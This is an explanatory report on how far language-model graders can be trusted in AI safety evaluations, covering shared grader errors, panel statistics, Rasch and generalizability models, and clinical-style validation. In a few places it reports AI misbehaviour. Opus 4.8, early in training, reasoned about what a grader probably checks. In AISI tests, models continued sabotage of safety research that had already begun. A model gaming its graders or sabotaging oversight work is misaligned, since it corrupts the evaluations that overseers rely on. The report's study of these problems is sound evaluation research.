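The constitution scores provide some evidence against simple self-preference. Opus 4.7 also graded its own transcripts, and it scored Opus 4.8's at least as highly as its own, within statistical error. A grader with a strong preference for its own text would more likely have given itself the higher score. Preference leakage is harder to assess because Anthropic says Opus 4.8's training data included text generated by other models but doesn't name them.

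Training could also make blind spots worse. Anthropic describes each constitution grader as targeting something concrete enough to serve as a direct training signal, though it doesn't say that it used these graders to train Opus 4.8. If a developer trained a model against a grader, the model would learn to avoid the failures the grader catches, and the remaining failures would mostly be ones the grader misses. The model would then score better than it should on a test that used the same grader or a closely related one. Early in its training, Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about how a grader might judge its work. In one task, scheduling a social media post, it listed what "the grader probably checks", although nobody had mentioned a grader. Anthropic didn't see clear instances of this in the final model.

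People could test for shared errors by labeling a sample of the constitution transcripts without knowing which model produced them. If Opus 4.7 missed more violations in Opus 4.8's transcripts than in an unrelated model's, the relationship between the two Opus models would be a likely cause. If it missed the same types of violation in every model's transcripts, the grader would have a general weakness.

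### What outside evaluators add

Anthropic also reports results from Petri, a set of open-source auditing tools, which Meridian Labs and AISI ran independently. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each graded every transcript, and their three scores were averaged. Opus 4.8 appeared to be the best-aligned publicly available model on nearly all of the six measures, which included deception and cooperation with misuse.

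This comparison included other developers' models, so bias towards Claude could have changed the ranking. If only Opus 4.7 was biased, averaging the three graders' scores would remove two thirds of the effect. But Anthropic's chart shows only the average. Separate scores for each grader would have let readers repeat Afrasyab's calculation and check whether Opus 4.7 scored Claude models more favorably than GPT-5.5 and Gemini did.

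The Petri results also come from fewer and less realistic scenarios. Petri used 346 starting instructions, about a quarter as many as Anthropic's internal audit, and simulated all its tools. Opus 4.7 was also one of the two investigator models that ran the conversations, so the weaknesses the graders could flag depended partly on what it probed.

AISI also ran its own tests of whether Opus 4.8 would sabotage AI safety research. It found no spontaneous attempts. When given a transcript in which sabotage had already begun, Opus 4.8 continued it 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Mythos Preview. These tests are more independent because AISI chose the scenarios, but the verdicts could still contain errors common to all graders.

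Anthropic still uses model graders in its newer reports, including the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. For that audit, cheema identifies the grader only as "a judge model". The audit's tools for reading the target model's internal states could expose reasoning that the target leaves out of its text. But a model still has to interpret the evidence, so a blind spot it shares with the target could affect this audit too.

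### Errors that unrelated graders share

Using graders from other developers should reduce favoritism, but it may not remove shared errors. To check, Afrasyab had two independent clinicians label 50 of the responses without knowing which model had written them or how the graders had scored them. Afrasyab also labeled them and agreed closely with the stricter clinician.

The stricter clinician approved 52% of the responses and the more lenient one 70%, and they disagreed on 26%. The four graders approved between 66% and 84%. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the more lenient clinician. How lenient the graders were therefore depends partly on which clinician's standard is right.

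The graders' mistakes overlapped far more than chance would predict. The stricter clinician rejected 24 of the 50 responses. GPT-5.5 approved 17 of those 24, Opus 16, Gemini 12 and Grok 9. If these errors had been independent, all four graders would have approved the same response about twice:

$$24 \times \frac{17}{24} \times \frac{16}{24} \times \frac{12}{24} \times \frac{9}{24} \approx 2.1$$

All four graders actually approved eight of them. The more lenient clinician rejected 15 responses. If the graders' errors were independent, all four would have approved about one of those 15, but there were five that all four approved. Some responses are probably harder to judge than others, which is enough to make even graders from different developers fail on the same ones.

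Of the 33 distinct prompts behind these responses, 24 were cut in the middle of a word, and 14 were still answerable after the cut. These flaws don't seem to explain the graders' leniency, because the gap between graders and people was larger on the medical questions that had lost important information. But Afrasyab alone decided which questions those were.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found a different sign that models may share assumptions. The study gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behavior and collected 2,500 of their responses to ordinary prompts. Between them, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated all the responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. No grader rated a model from its own developer, so favoritism towards its own developer's models can't explain the results.

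Responsiveness, one of the five traits, describes how well a model adapts to and engages with the user. On this trait, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the graders' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. One possible reason for the gap is that training gives many models a similar idea of a good assistant, which influences both how they describe themselves and how they grade others.

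The evidence for this is thin. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04), with no correction for testing several traits. Human ratings were also noisier, although correcting for that raises the 0.18 only to 0.26. The pattern didn't appear on guardedness, which covers caution and refusals and is the trait closest to safety. On that trait, the models' self-descriptions matched neither the graders' ratings nor people's, while graders and people agreed fairly well (correlation 0.63). Contreras gives developers a reason to check graders against people on broad qualities such as helpfulness, but doesn't show that graders misjudge refusals.

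### Why panels help less than expected

A panel should be more accurate than a single grader because some of its members' errors cancel out. How much they cancel depends on how often the graders make the same errors. Suppose that *k* graders score each response, that their errors have the same variance *σ*², and that any two graders' errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the panel's average error is

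$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)r\right]$$

With *n* independent graders, it would be *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent graders that the panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Five graders with an error correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent graders.

| Error correlation | 3 graders | 5 graders | 20 graders | No limit on graders |
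|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.6, going from five graders to 20 quadruples the cost and barely improves the panel. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 would improve a panel of three more than adding any number of graders at 0.6.

This formula applies to averaged scores. For majority votes, Zongyou Yang and colleagues use a statistical model in which some items are harder than others, so graders tend to be right or wrong together. If five independent graders are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.6, the majority is right only 81% of the time in their model, barely more often than one grader.

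They tested the model on panels made by sampling the same grader several times, with each sample choosing the better of two responses. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, the error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 graders and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax graders. By the formula for averages, five votes from a Qwen3 grader are equivalent to barely more than one independent vote, and five from a MiniMax grader to about 1.3 or 1.4. Predictions of the panel's accuracy on LLMBar were typically off by 8 points when they assumed independent errors, and by under 1 point when they allowed for correlation.

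High correlations are unsurprising when every vote comes from the same model, but panels that mixed models from different families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Zongyou Yang and colleagues conclude that mixing families isn't enough when every grader receives the same prompt. The correlations may be different on safety tests, so a developer would need to measure them on labeled safety responses. Measuring only how often graders agree wouldn't show whether they share errors, because graders can agree when they are all right or when they all make the same mistake.

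Changing the voting rule can reduce one type of error while increasing another. When approval from two of the four graders in Afrasyab's study was enough, the panel let through 16 responses that the stricter clinician had rejected, almost as many as GPT-5.5 did alone. Requiring all four to approve reduced this to eight, but it raised the number of responses wrongly rejected, by the more lenient clinician's standard, from three to nine. The unanimous rule made the panel stricter but not much better at telling safe responses from unsafe ones.

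Adding graders doesn't reduce a bias that they all share. If each grader underestimates the violation rate by 2 percentage points on average, a true rate of 10% will come out at about 8%, whether the developer uses three graders or 300. The formula doesn't capture this because it describes how errors vary around their average. A larger panel would only make the 8% more stable, which a reader could easily mistake for accuracy.

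## What can psychometric models of raters show about a model grader?

Exam boards had to deal with inconsistent markers long before anyone used language models to grade. A student whose essay goes to a lenient marker gets a better grade than an equally good student whose essay goes to a harsh one. Psychometrics, the statistical study of tests, has methods for separating the marker's contribution to a score from the student's. These methods apply quite directly to model graders, with a response in place of the essay and a grader in place of the marker.

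The Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) describes the traditional safeguard of training markers, calculating how well they agree and showing that agreement is high. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, objects that markers can agree closely and still be inaccurate, and that an agreement figure doesn't show which marker is causing problems. Correlation is also inadequate because it ignores any constant difference in strictness between markers.

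### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model treats each score as the sum of several separate influences, which psychometricians call facets. Suppose that grader *j* scores response *n* on criterion *i* of a rubric. The model predicts the odds of score *k* against the score just below it:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{score is } k)}{\Pr(\text{score is } k-1)} = \theta_n - \left(\delta_i + \alpha_j + \tau_k\right)$$

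- *θ* is the response's level, meaning how much of the measured quality it has (here, safety).
- *δ* is the criterion's difficulty, which is higher if few responses do well on it.
- *α* is the grader's severity.
- *τ* is the threshold for score *k*, meaning how hard it is to move up from the score below.

The units are logits, or log-odds. One extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose two graders each give five responses a pass or a fail on one criterion. If the difficulty and threshold are set to zero, the chance of a pass depends only on the response's level and the grader's severity.

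| Response | Safety level *θ* | Chance of a pass from a lenient grader (*α* = −1) | Chance of a pass from a strict grader (*α* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 98% | 88% |
| B | 2 | 95% | 73% |
| C | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| D | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| E | −1 | 50% | 12% |
| Average | | 81% | 50% |

The graders rank the responses identically, but the expected violation rate is 19% with the lenient grader and 50% with the strict one. Their strictness always differs by 2 logits, but the effect on the chance of a pass ranges from 10 percentage points for response A to 46 for response D. For an obvious refusal with a safety level of 6, the effect would be under 1 point. A change of grader therefore matters most on a benchmark with many borderline responses.

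If both graders score the same responses, an evaluator can estimate the 2-logit difference and adjust for it. With only one grader, the evaluator can't separate the grader's severity from the responses' levels, because adding 1 to the severity and 1 to every response's level leaves all the predictions unchanged. A violation rate of 6.3% therefore fits a safe chatbot with a strict grader and a less safe chatbot with a lenient grader equally well. Adding graders would show which ones are stricter than others, but only labels from people could show whether any of them is too strict.

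### Halo, central tendency and differential rater functioning

Eckes considers severity the most pervasive and harmful rater effect, but raters can go wrong in other ways.

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression influences scores on criteria that should be separate. For example, a grader scoring a transcript for honesty and harm avoidance may give high marks on both to a target model that is polite and careful throughout but lies about having run a test. Good results on several criteria would then be weaker evidence than they appear, because they partly reflect the same impression.

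Central tendency means giving too many scores near the middle of the scale. Some early jailbreak tests counted an attack as successful only if it scored 10 out of 10, so a grader that avoided the ends of the scale would have found almost no successful attacks.

Differential rater functioning means that a rater is stricter in some identifiable circumstances than in others. A grader might fail medical advice in English and pass the same advice in Swahili. Another example is the self-preference that Afrasyab looked for, where strictness depends on who wrote the response. This effect harms comparisons more than general severity does, because it can put the wrong model ahead.

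### An audit of essay graders

Sunkavalli's essay data, which showed how much a new version can shift scores, came from a broader audit of rater effects. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, though the only evidence for that order is Sunkavalli's own records. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each scored all the Portuguese essays three times, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays.

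The graders differed most in severity. On the Portuguese essays, which were marked from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B's marks averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below. Every grader's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a grader by its correlation would not have seen this 219-point gap.

The two trained human markers of each set of English essays differed in average strictness by at most 1% of the scale, while the eleven model graders spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven graders tend to span a wider range than two, but after allowing for this, the model graders' average strictness was still 8 to 15 times as spread out.

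These differences matter most when essays are graded against a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human marks but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. Adjusting its scores for severity, using 100 human-marked essays, corrected the average and cut these wrong fails to 10%, but another 16% of the essays then wrongly passed. About a quarter of the essays therefore still got the wrong result. The human marks aren't perfect either, so some of those errors may be the human markers' rather than the model's.

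The same correction may not suit every response. The graders were harsher with good essays than with weak ones on two of the four sets of English essays, showed no such pattern on a third, and were harsher with weak ones on the fourth. In a safety test, a correction based on blatant violations and plain refusals could likewise be wrong for borderline responses.

Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the model graders had slightly more halo than people, but it used model scores on Portuguese essays and human scores on English ones. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same English essays, no model grader had more halo than the more affected of the two human markers. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether model graders have more halo than people.

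The remedy, scoring each criterion in a separate call, looks more promising. It roughly halved the halo effect in a test of six graders. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for its main results to reduce this effect. In safety tests, though, separate calls also let false alarms add up.

### Models as raters of hate speech

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied the Rasch model to a subject closer to safety. Nine language models answered ten questions about social media comments, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. More than 11,000 people had already rated comments using these questions, so Sachdeva and Boudol could place the models on a scale calibrated with human ratings.

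All nine models were more ready than the median human rater to rate comments as hateful. (The paper calls this low severity, because in a Rasch model a severe rater is reluctant to give high scores, and here a high score means more hateful.) The difference varied by question, which a single severity figure for each model would have hidden. The models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech overall, and generally more reluctant than their other answers would predict to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol's reading of the largest disagreements suggests that the models took these questions more literally than people did.

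The Rasch model can also test the answer scale. Each step up the scale should require a more hateful comment than the last. For the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the steps were out of order, so at least one of the five answers was not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. Agreement statistics showed little sign of this problem, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 on the violence question. A developer who uses a harm scale from 0 to 4 could run this check before treating a 3 and a 4 as different findings.

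Sachdeva and Boudol also found differential rater functioning, meaning that a model's strictness changed with the group a comment targeted. The change was statistically significant for 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. Every model rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than its general strictness predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. These changes are relative to human ratings, so biases among the human raters could explain some of them.

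Reversing the order of the questions almost halved GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing a more hateful answer over the next less hateful one. Question order had a significant effect only for the four least capable of the nine models.

### What may not transfer to safety tests

Neither study had models grade a chatbot's responses, and a grader's severity on one task poorly predicts its severity on another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient grader on the Portuguese essays, but it gave the English essays much lower marks than the human markers did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest grader in Portuguese but ranked in the middle in English. On the same Portuguese essays, replacing five separate criteria with one overall score changed some graders' severity by most of a standard deviation. Developers would therefore need to measure severity on their own safety test, with their own rubric.

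The Rasch model can also show less about a grader that gives safety verdicts. If the only options are safe and unsafe, the grader has no middle category to overuse, so the model can't detect central tendency. If only 12 responses out of 200 are unsafe, there is little evidence about how the grader treats different kinds of violation. Many safety graders reason at length before scoring, but Sunkavalli's graders couldn't because their answers were limited to 100 tokens (short pieces of text).

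The Rasch model also assumes that all the items measure one underlying quality, which may not be true of safety. "Safety" covers both copyright and biological weapons, and a response's score on one may be a poor predictor of its score on the other. The Council of Europe's guide warns that the model's main advantage, severity estimates that don't depend on which responses a grader saw, holds only when the data fit the model.

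Language models often fit the Rasch model badly because they are too predictable. A common measure of fit, called infit, is about 1 when scores vary around the predictions as much as the Rasch model implies, and lower when they vary less. In Sunkavalli's audit, infit ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a language model answered survey questions in the role of different people, and its infit was between 0.45 and 0.68 on 12 of 14 questions, compared with 0.80 to 1.27 for real respondents. An infit near 1 doesn't guarantee a good grader, since Jin and Eckes (2022) found infit unsuitable for detecting central tendency.

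Because the Rasch model fit poorly, Sunkavalli used it only to describe the scores and checked its results against plain averages, which put the graders in the same order. The averages could be compared because every grader had scored every essay. Human markers usually see only some of the essays, so exam boards need a statistical model to compare them fairly. A developer can run all its graders on all the responses and compare their violation rates. The Rasch model is then most useful for finding interactions, such as a grader that is strict about violence and lenient about fraud.

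### Generalizability theory and what to repeat

Generalizability theory helps an evaluator decide whether extra grading calls should use more graders, use more wordings of the instructions, or repeat the same setup. The evaluator first runs a small study in which several graders, each with several wordings, score the same outputs several times. Statistical software then divides the variance in the scores among these sources. This table shows the division for the Portuguese essays in Sunkavalli's study, which were all graded with the same wording.

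| Source of variation | Share of variance | Equivalent in a safety test | What reduces the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays and their topics | 60.2% | Some outputs are safer than others | Not an error when scoring single outputs |
| Graders | 16.7% | One grader is stricter with everything | More graders, or calibration |
| Grader and essay together | 14.3% | Graders disagree about particular outputs | More graders |
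| Grader and topic together | 1.0% | A grader is stricter about one type of harm | More graders |
| Reruns | 7.8% | A grader changes its verdict on the same output | More reruns |

The next step is to predict how reliable other designs would be. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated scores, where reliability means the share of variance in the final scores that reflects real differences between responses. One grader with one wording has a reliability of 0.74. Running it five times raises this only to 0.78, while running three different graders once each raises it to 0.87 with fewer calls. Reruns help less because they average out only the last source in the table.

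A violation rate needs a slightly different calculation, because it is an average over many outputs. With *N* outputs, *M* graders, *V* wordings and *R* runs, its variance is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{output}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{output}\times\text{grader}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}\times\text{grader}}}{VM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}}{NMVR}$$

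The grader term isn't divided by the number of outputs, so a larger test set can't reduce it. Suppose the violation rate is about 6% on 200 prompts, and the rates that acceptable graders would report have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The choice of prompts contributes a standard error of 1.7 points, and the total, ignoring the other terms, is 3.4. Using 20,000 prompts would reduce the total only to 3.0, while using three graders on the original 200 prompts would reduce it to 2.4. The usual confidence interval counts only the error from the choice of prompts, so with 20,000 prompts it would be very narrow and may well miss the average rate across acceptable graders.

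Messing (2026) did this calculation for the AILuminate safety benchmark in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using three graders and 141 responses from four target models. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and graders' disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions alone accounted for less than 0.5%, but the combination of wording and grader accounted for 12.4%. Rewording the instructions made some graders stricter and others more lenient, and these changes mostly cancelled out across the panel, which could not happen for a developer using only one grader.

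Messing projects that using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Five wordings and eight reruns would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

These shares are rough because they rest on three graders. Kishore's simulation also had three, and its estimate of the variance between them was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 4.14. Messing got similar results after dropping each grader in turn, but that can't show how a grader outside the panel would behave. MLCommons, which runs AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work.

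A better rubric may help more than a larger panel. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had models grade exam answers using a detailed rubric built around the official answer. The choice of grader accounted for 0.2% of the variance in scores, compared with 16.7% for Sunkavalli's essays. Without the rubric, the graders agreed less. Few safety tests have an official answer, but a developer can still settle questions in the rubric such as whether a chatbot may give financial advice, which the graders in Vishnubhotla's study had to decide for themselves.

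An evaluator can also treat a particular panel of graders as the measuring instrument, so that differences between graders no longer count as error. In Kishore's example, this raises the reliability of three graders with four wordings from 0.93 to 0.98 without changing any scores. The claim becomes narrower, because the result now applies only to those three graders rather than to any competent grader. A report that gives a violation rate without naming the graders can't support this narrower claim, because readers don't know which panel it refers to.

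### When a reliability figure describes the test set

Some reliability statistics need only one grader and no human labels, which makes them tempting. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that they may reveal very little about the grader. One of them is KR-20, which measures how consistently a checklist of *K* yes-or-no items separates good responses from bad:

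$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{s^2}\right)$$

Here *p* is the share of responses that get a "yes" on an item, and *s*² is the variance of the total scores. The formula does not separate the grader's mistakes from real differences between responses.

Zhu assembled 210 short science answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded them, and 180 of its outputs were readable. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect grader would therefore have scored about the same as Haiku, so 0.52 shouldn't be read as a measure of Haiku's reliability. The close match is partly luck, because Haiku's mistakes tended to occur together. If they had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have been about 0.47.

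Zhu then simulated graders with Haiku's error rate of 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied in completeness. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. In a safety test, KR-20 will tend to fall if the target model becomes so safe that nearly all its responses are alike, even with a perfect grader. The reliability figures in Kishore's example have the same weakness, because they also depend on how much the responses differ.

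Another statistic, the dependability index, can be mistaken for the chance that a pass/fail decision is correct. With a pass mark of five items, Haiku's decisions were right 93% of the time, but its index was 0.60. The index for the correct verdicts was 0.54.

Zhu recommends publishing any such statistic with its value for the correct labels and the grader's error rates. Haiku's error rates were much more informative than its KR-20. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. The experiment used one grader and artificial answers, so these rates won't apply elsewhere, but the problem with the formula doesn't depend on the grader or the answers.

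### Consistent graders with the same bias

A bias that all the graders share can raise their measured reliability. Kishore simulated such a bias by making every model grader reward longer responses more than the human raters did. Differences in length then counted towards reliability as if they were real differences in quality. The graders' average score correlated at 0.88 with the human average and passed the usual checks for agreement with people. Kishore found the bias only by testing whether the gap between the model and human scores grew with response length. A safety evaluator could run the same test for opening apologies, which most of the graders in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study favored.

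That test needs human labels, and even an evaluator with a small budget should collect some of them for a random sample of responses, not only for responses on which the graders disagree. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one Rasch model to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings by 17 small open language models, then looked for summaries whose ratings were far from the predictions. When they used only expert human raters and the larger language models, the two groups' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.69, but their correlation on which summaries had hard-to-predict ratings was only 0.09. If safety grading is similar, the graders will agree on many of the responses that people find difficult.

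## What would it take to validate a grader as a clinical instrument?

Medical researchers validate a diagnostic test by giving it to a group of patients and comparing its results with those of the best available method for diagnosing the disease. An evaluator can validate a model grader the same way, by running it on the target model's responses and comparing its judgments about which ones violate the safety policy with reference labels from people who apply that policy.

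### What a diagnostic accuracy study needs

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that a report on a medical test's accuracy should include. The list covers only reporting and sets no pass mark, but it can also guide study design, because authors can't report a step they skipped. The table adapts its main requirements to a model grader and adds a last row on later changes to the test, which a checklist for single studies doesn't cover.

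| What medicine asks for | What an evaluator would do with a model grader |
|---|---|
| A stated intended use | Decide whether the grader will pick out responses for human review, estimate a violation rate or rank models |
| An independent reference standard | Have qualified people label the responses under the written policy, without the grader's help |
| Blinded reading | Hide the grader's verdicts and the target model's name from the labelers, and hide the labels from the grader |
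| Cases across the real range | Include blatant, subtle and partial violations, and safe responses that resemble violations |
| Accuracy in both directions | Report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and the four counts behind them |
| Rules fixed in advance | Choose the cutoff, the sample size and the treatment of unreadable verdicts before seeing any results |
| Revalidation after changes | Repeat the study when the grading model, its rubric or the kind of target model changes |

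Validation requires blinding the human labelers to the grader's verdicts and keeping their labels out of the grader's input and training data. People who have seen the grader's verdict may lean towards it, which would make the grader look more accurate than it is. Keeping the labels from the grader is harder with a language model than with a blood test, because a public set of labeled responses can end up in a newer model's training data.

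The range of cases in the validation set matters because, as Bossuyt and colleagues point out, sensitivity and specificity are not fixed properties of a test. Suppose a grader catches 99% of blatant violations and 60% of subtle ones. If 90% of the violations in the validation set are blatant, its measured sensitivity is 95%. If only 30% of a newer target model's violations are blatant, the same grader's sensitivity is 72%. Specificity also depends on the cases, because some safe responses are harder to recognize as safe than others. A flat refusal is easy, while a history of lock-picking that doesn't teach the reader how to do it is harder.

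A real grader has shown a drop of this kind. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, cites one in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its kappa with human annotators fell from 0.78 on the original concepts to 0.24 on altered ones. Researchers can also bias a test set without meaning to. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* warns against choosing only high-quality cases, or taking cases from unusual clinics instead of sampling at random.

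That paper applies a second set of guidelines, the 2011 Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS). Its 15 items include describing the raters and how the researchers chose the raters and cases. A third set, COSMIN, covers health measurement instruments more broadly. *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment* explains that the COSMIN group developed its framework mainly for questionnaires that patients fill in themselves, so GRRAS is the closer fit for a grader.

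Both sets of guidelines distinguish agreement from reliability, which people often confuse. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* defines agreement as whether scores are identical and reliability as how well scores distinguish subjects. COSMIN likewise defines reliability as a proportion of the total variance in scores. A grader can therefore be reliable while scoring everything too high. Reliability may be enough for ranking models, but measuring a violation rate requires agreement because the rate is an absolute level. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* advises researchers to decide which of the two they want before collecting data.

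Researchers don't always follow reporting guidelines. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of emergency ultrasound and found that they reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items.

### Why raw agreement misleads when violations are rare

Many evaluators still summarize a grader's accuracy as the percentage of responses on which it agreed with people. Suppose people label 20 of 1,000 responses unsafe. A grader that passes everything agrees with them on 98% of responses, while a grader that catches 18 of the 20 violations and wrongly flags 39 of the 980 safe responses agrees with them on 95.9%.

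| | Passes everything | Catches 18, wrongly flags 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 90% |
| Specificity | 100% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.45 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The grader that detects nothing scores higher on agreement than the second grader. Kappa corrects this, but it also depends on how common violations are. If half of the responses were unsafe, the second grader would have a kappa of 0.86 with the same sensitivity and specificity.

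Macro-F1, which is common in medical benchmarks, averages the F1 scores for the two labels, giving them equal weight. The F1 score for a label is twice the number of times the grader and the reference both used it, divided by the number of times the grader used it plus the number of times the reference did. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses macro-F1 because an imbalance between the labels affects it less than raw agreement. Macro-F1 still combines both kinds of error in one number, so it can't replace sensitivity and specificity.

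The problem also occurs in practice. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) studied graders that assess how chatbots treat people in psychological distress. A psychologist read 173 chatbot turns and marked a possible crisis in 12 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 10 of those 12 and 15 turns the psychologist had not marked, so it agreed with the psychologist on 90.2% of the turns. A grader that never flagged anything would have agreed on 93.1%.

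Whether Claude's 15 extra flags matter depends on the intended use. Keeman and Keeman want a screen that sends worrying conversations to a person, so a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary review, while a missed crisis could lead to a death. The same grader would be poor at measuring how often crises occur, because it would put the share of turns with a crisis at 14.5%, about twice the psychologist's 6.9%.

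Twelve cases are also too few to measure sensitivity well. If a grader catches 10 of 12, its estimated sensitivity is 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 98%. If 2% of responses are unsafe, an evaluator who samples at random must have people label about 5,000 of them to find 100 violations. Labeling every response the grader flagged and a random sample of the rest needs fewer labels, with the sample weighted to represent all the unflagged responses. But a few labels can then change the estimate substantially. If people read one in ten of the unflagged responses, each missed violation they find counts as ten.

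Expert labels are expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) puts an oncologist's time at up to $500 an hour. Its method draws 20 candidate samples and measures how closely the grader agrees with other language models on each. People then label the sample where that agreement is closest to the agreement on the full set. This required 32.5% fewer labels than random selection. But the method estimates correlations and similar measures, not sensitivity, and because it uses models' scores to choose the sample, it does nothing to steer people towards violations that all the models miss.

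### How clinical trials certify and recheck their raters

Drug trials for depression depend on people who interview patients and score their symptoms, because no blood test measures the severity of depression. A badly trained rater can hide a drug's effect, so researchers treat raters as instruments that need checking before and during the trial.

*A new approach to rater training and certification* (Kobak, Lipsitz and colleagues, 2005) describes how one large depression trial trained and certified its raters. The 46 raters first took an online course on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression. Each then interviewed depressed patients while a trainer watched by teleconference and scored the rater's technique. Raters who failed got feedback and up to two more attempts, each with a different trainer who didn't know the earlier result or which attempt it was. The trial excluded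 the three raters who failed all three attempts. Average scores rose from 9.05 on the first attempt to 11.58 on the second, though chance probably explains some of the rise, because only raters who had done badly tried again.

Evaluators of model graders most often need the blinded re-examination. A developer who rewrites a grader's prompt until it passes on the same 200 labeled responses may only have fitted the prompt to those responses. Each new attempt should use responses the developer hasn't seen.

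Trials also need a standard for certifying raters. *A rasch model to test the cross-cultural validity* describes one for a scale of schizophrenia symptoms. Raters must reach an intraclass correlation of 0.80 with an expert score. (This coefficient estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between patients, and a perfect result is 1.) Four or five psychiatrists or psychologists rate each recorded interview independently before setting its expert score.

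Checks on a grader should continue after certification, as they do for raters in some clinical trials. In *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis*, assessors must agree with the trial's coordinators on more than 80% of ratings before they begin, and the coordinators repeat the check every four to six months. In *The impact of Duration of Untreated Psychosis on functioning*, raters took a new test after every 20 patients enrolled. *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* draws on five trials in which independent raters rescored interviews from recordings. The equivalent of rescoring for a model grader is to have people label a fresh sample of responses from every evaluation, not only the one used for validation.

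Rothman, Yavorsky and colleagues (2011), in *Quantifying rater drift on the HAM-D*, had 167 trained raters score two recorded interviews and tested them again 12 months later. The raters' consistency with each other barely changed (their intraclass correlation went from 0.752 to 0.730), but their concordance with expert ratings fell from 99.3% to 87%. A trial that tracked only consistency would have missed most of this change. The evidence is limited because it rests on two interviews and most of the researchers worked for a company that trains raters. Still, it is a reason to recheck graders against people and not just against other graders.

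Patrick, Farrell and colleagues (2025) write in *Testing Industry Assumptions About Raters’ Clinical Experience and Performance* that trials of Alzheimer's treatments differ widely in how rigorously they qualify raters, often because time or money is short. Some sponsors admit raters who don't meet the trial's own criteria.

For a model grader, rechecking after each change matters more than rechecking every few months. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recommends locking the grader's version and fully validating every update before use. It also recommends regular tests on sentinel cases, which are fixed cases with known answers, and an alert if performance moves more than 5% from its baseline.

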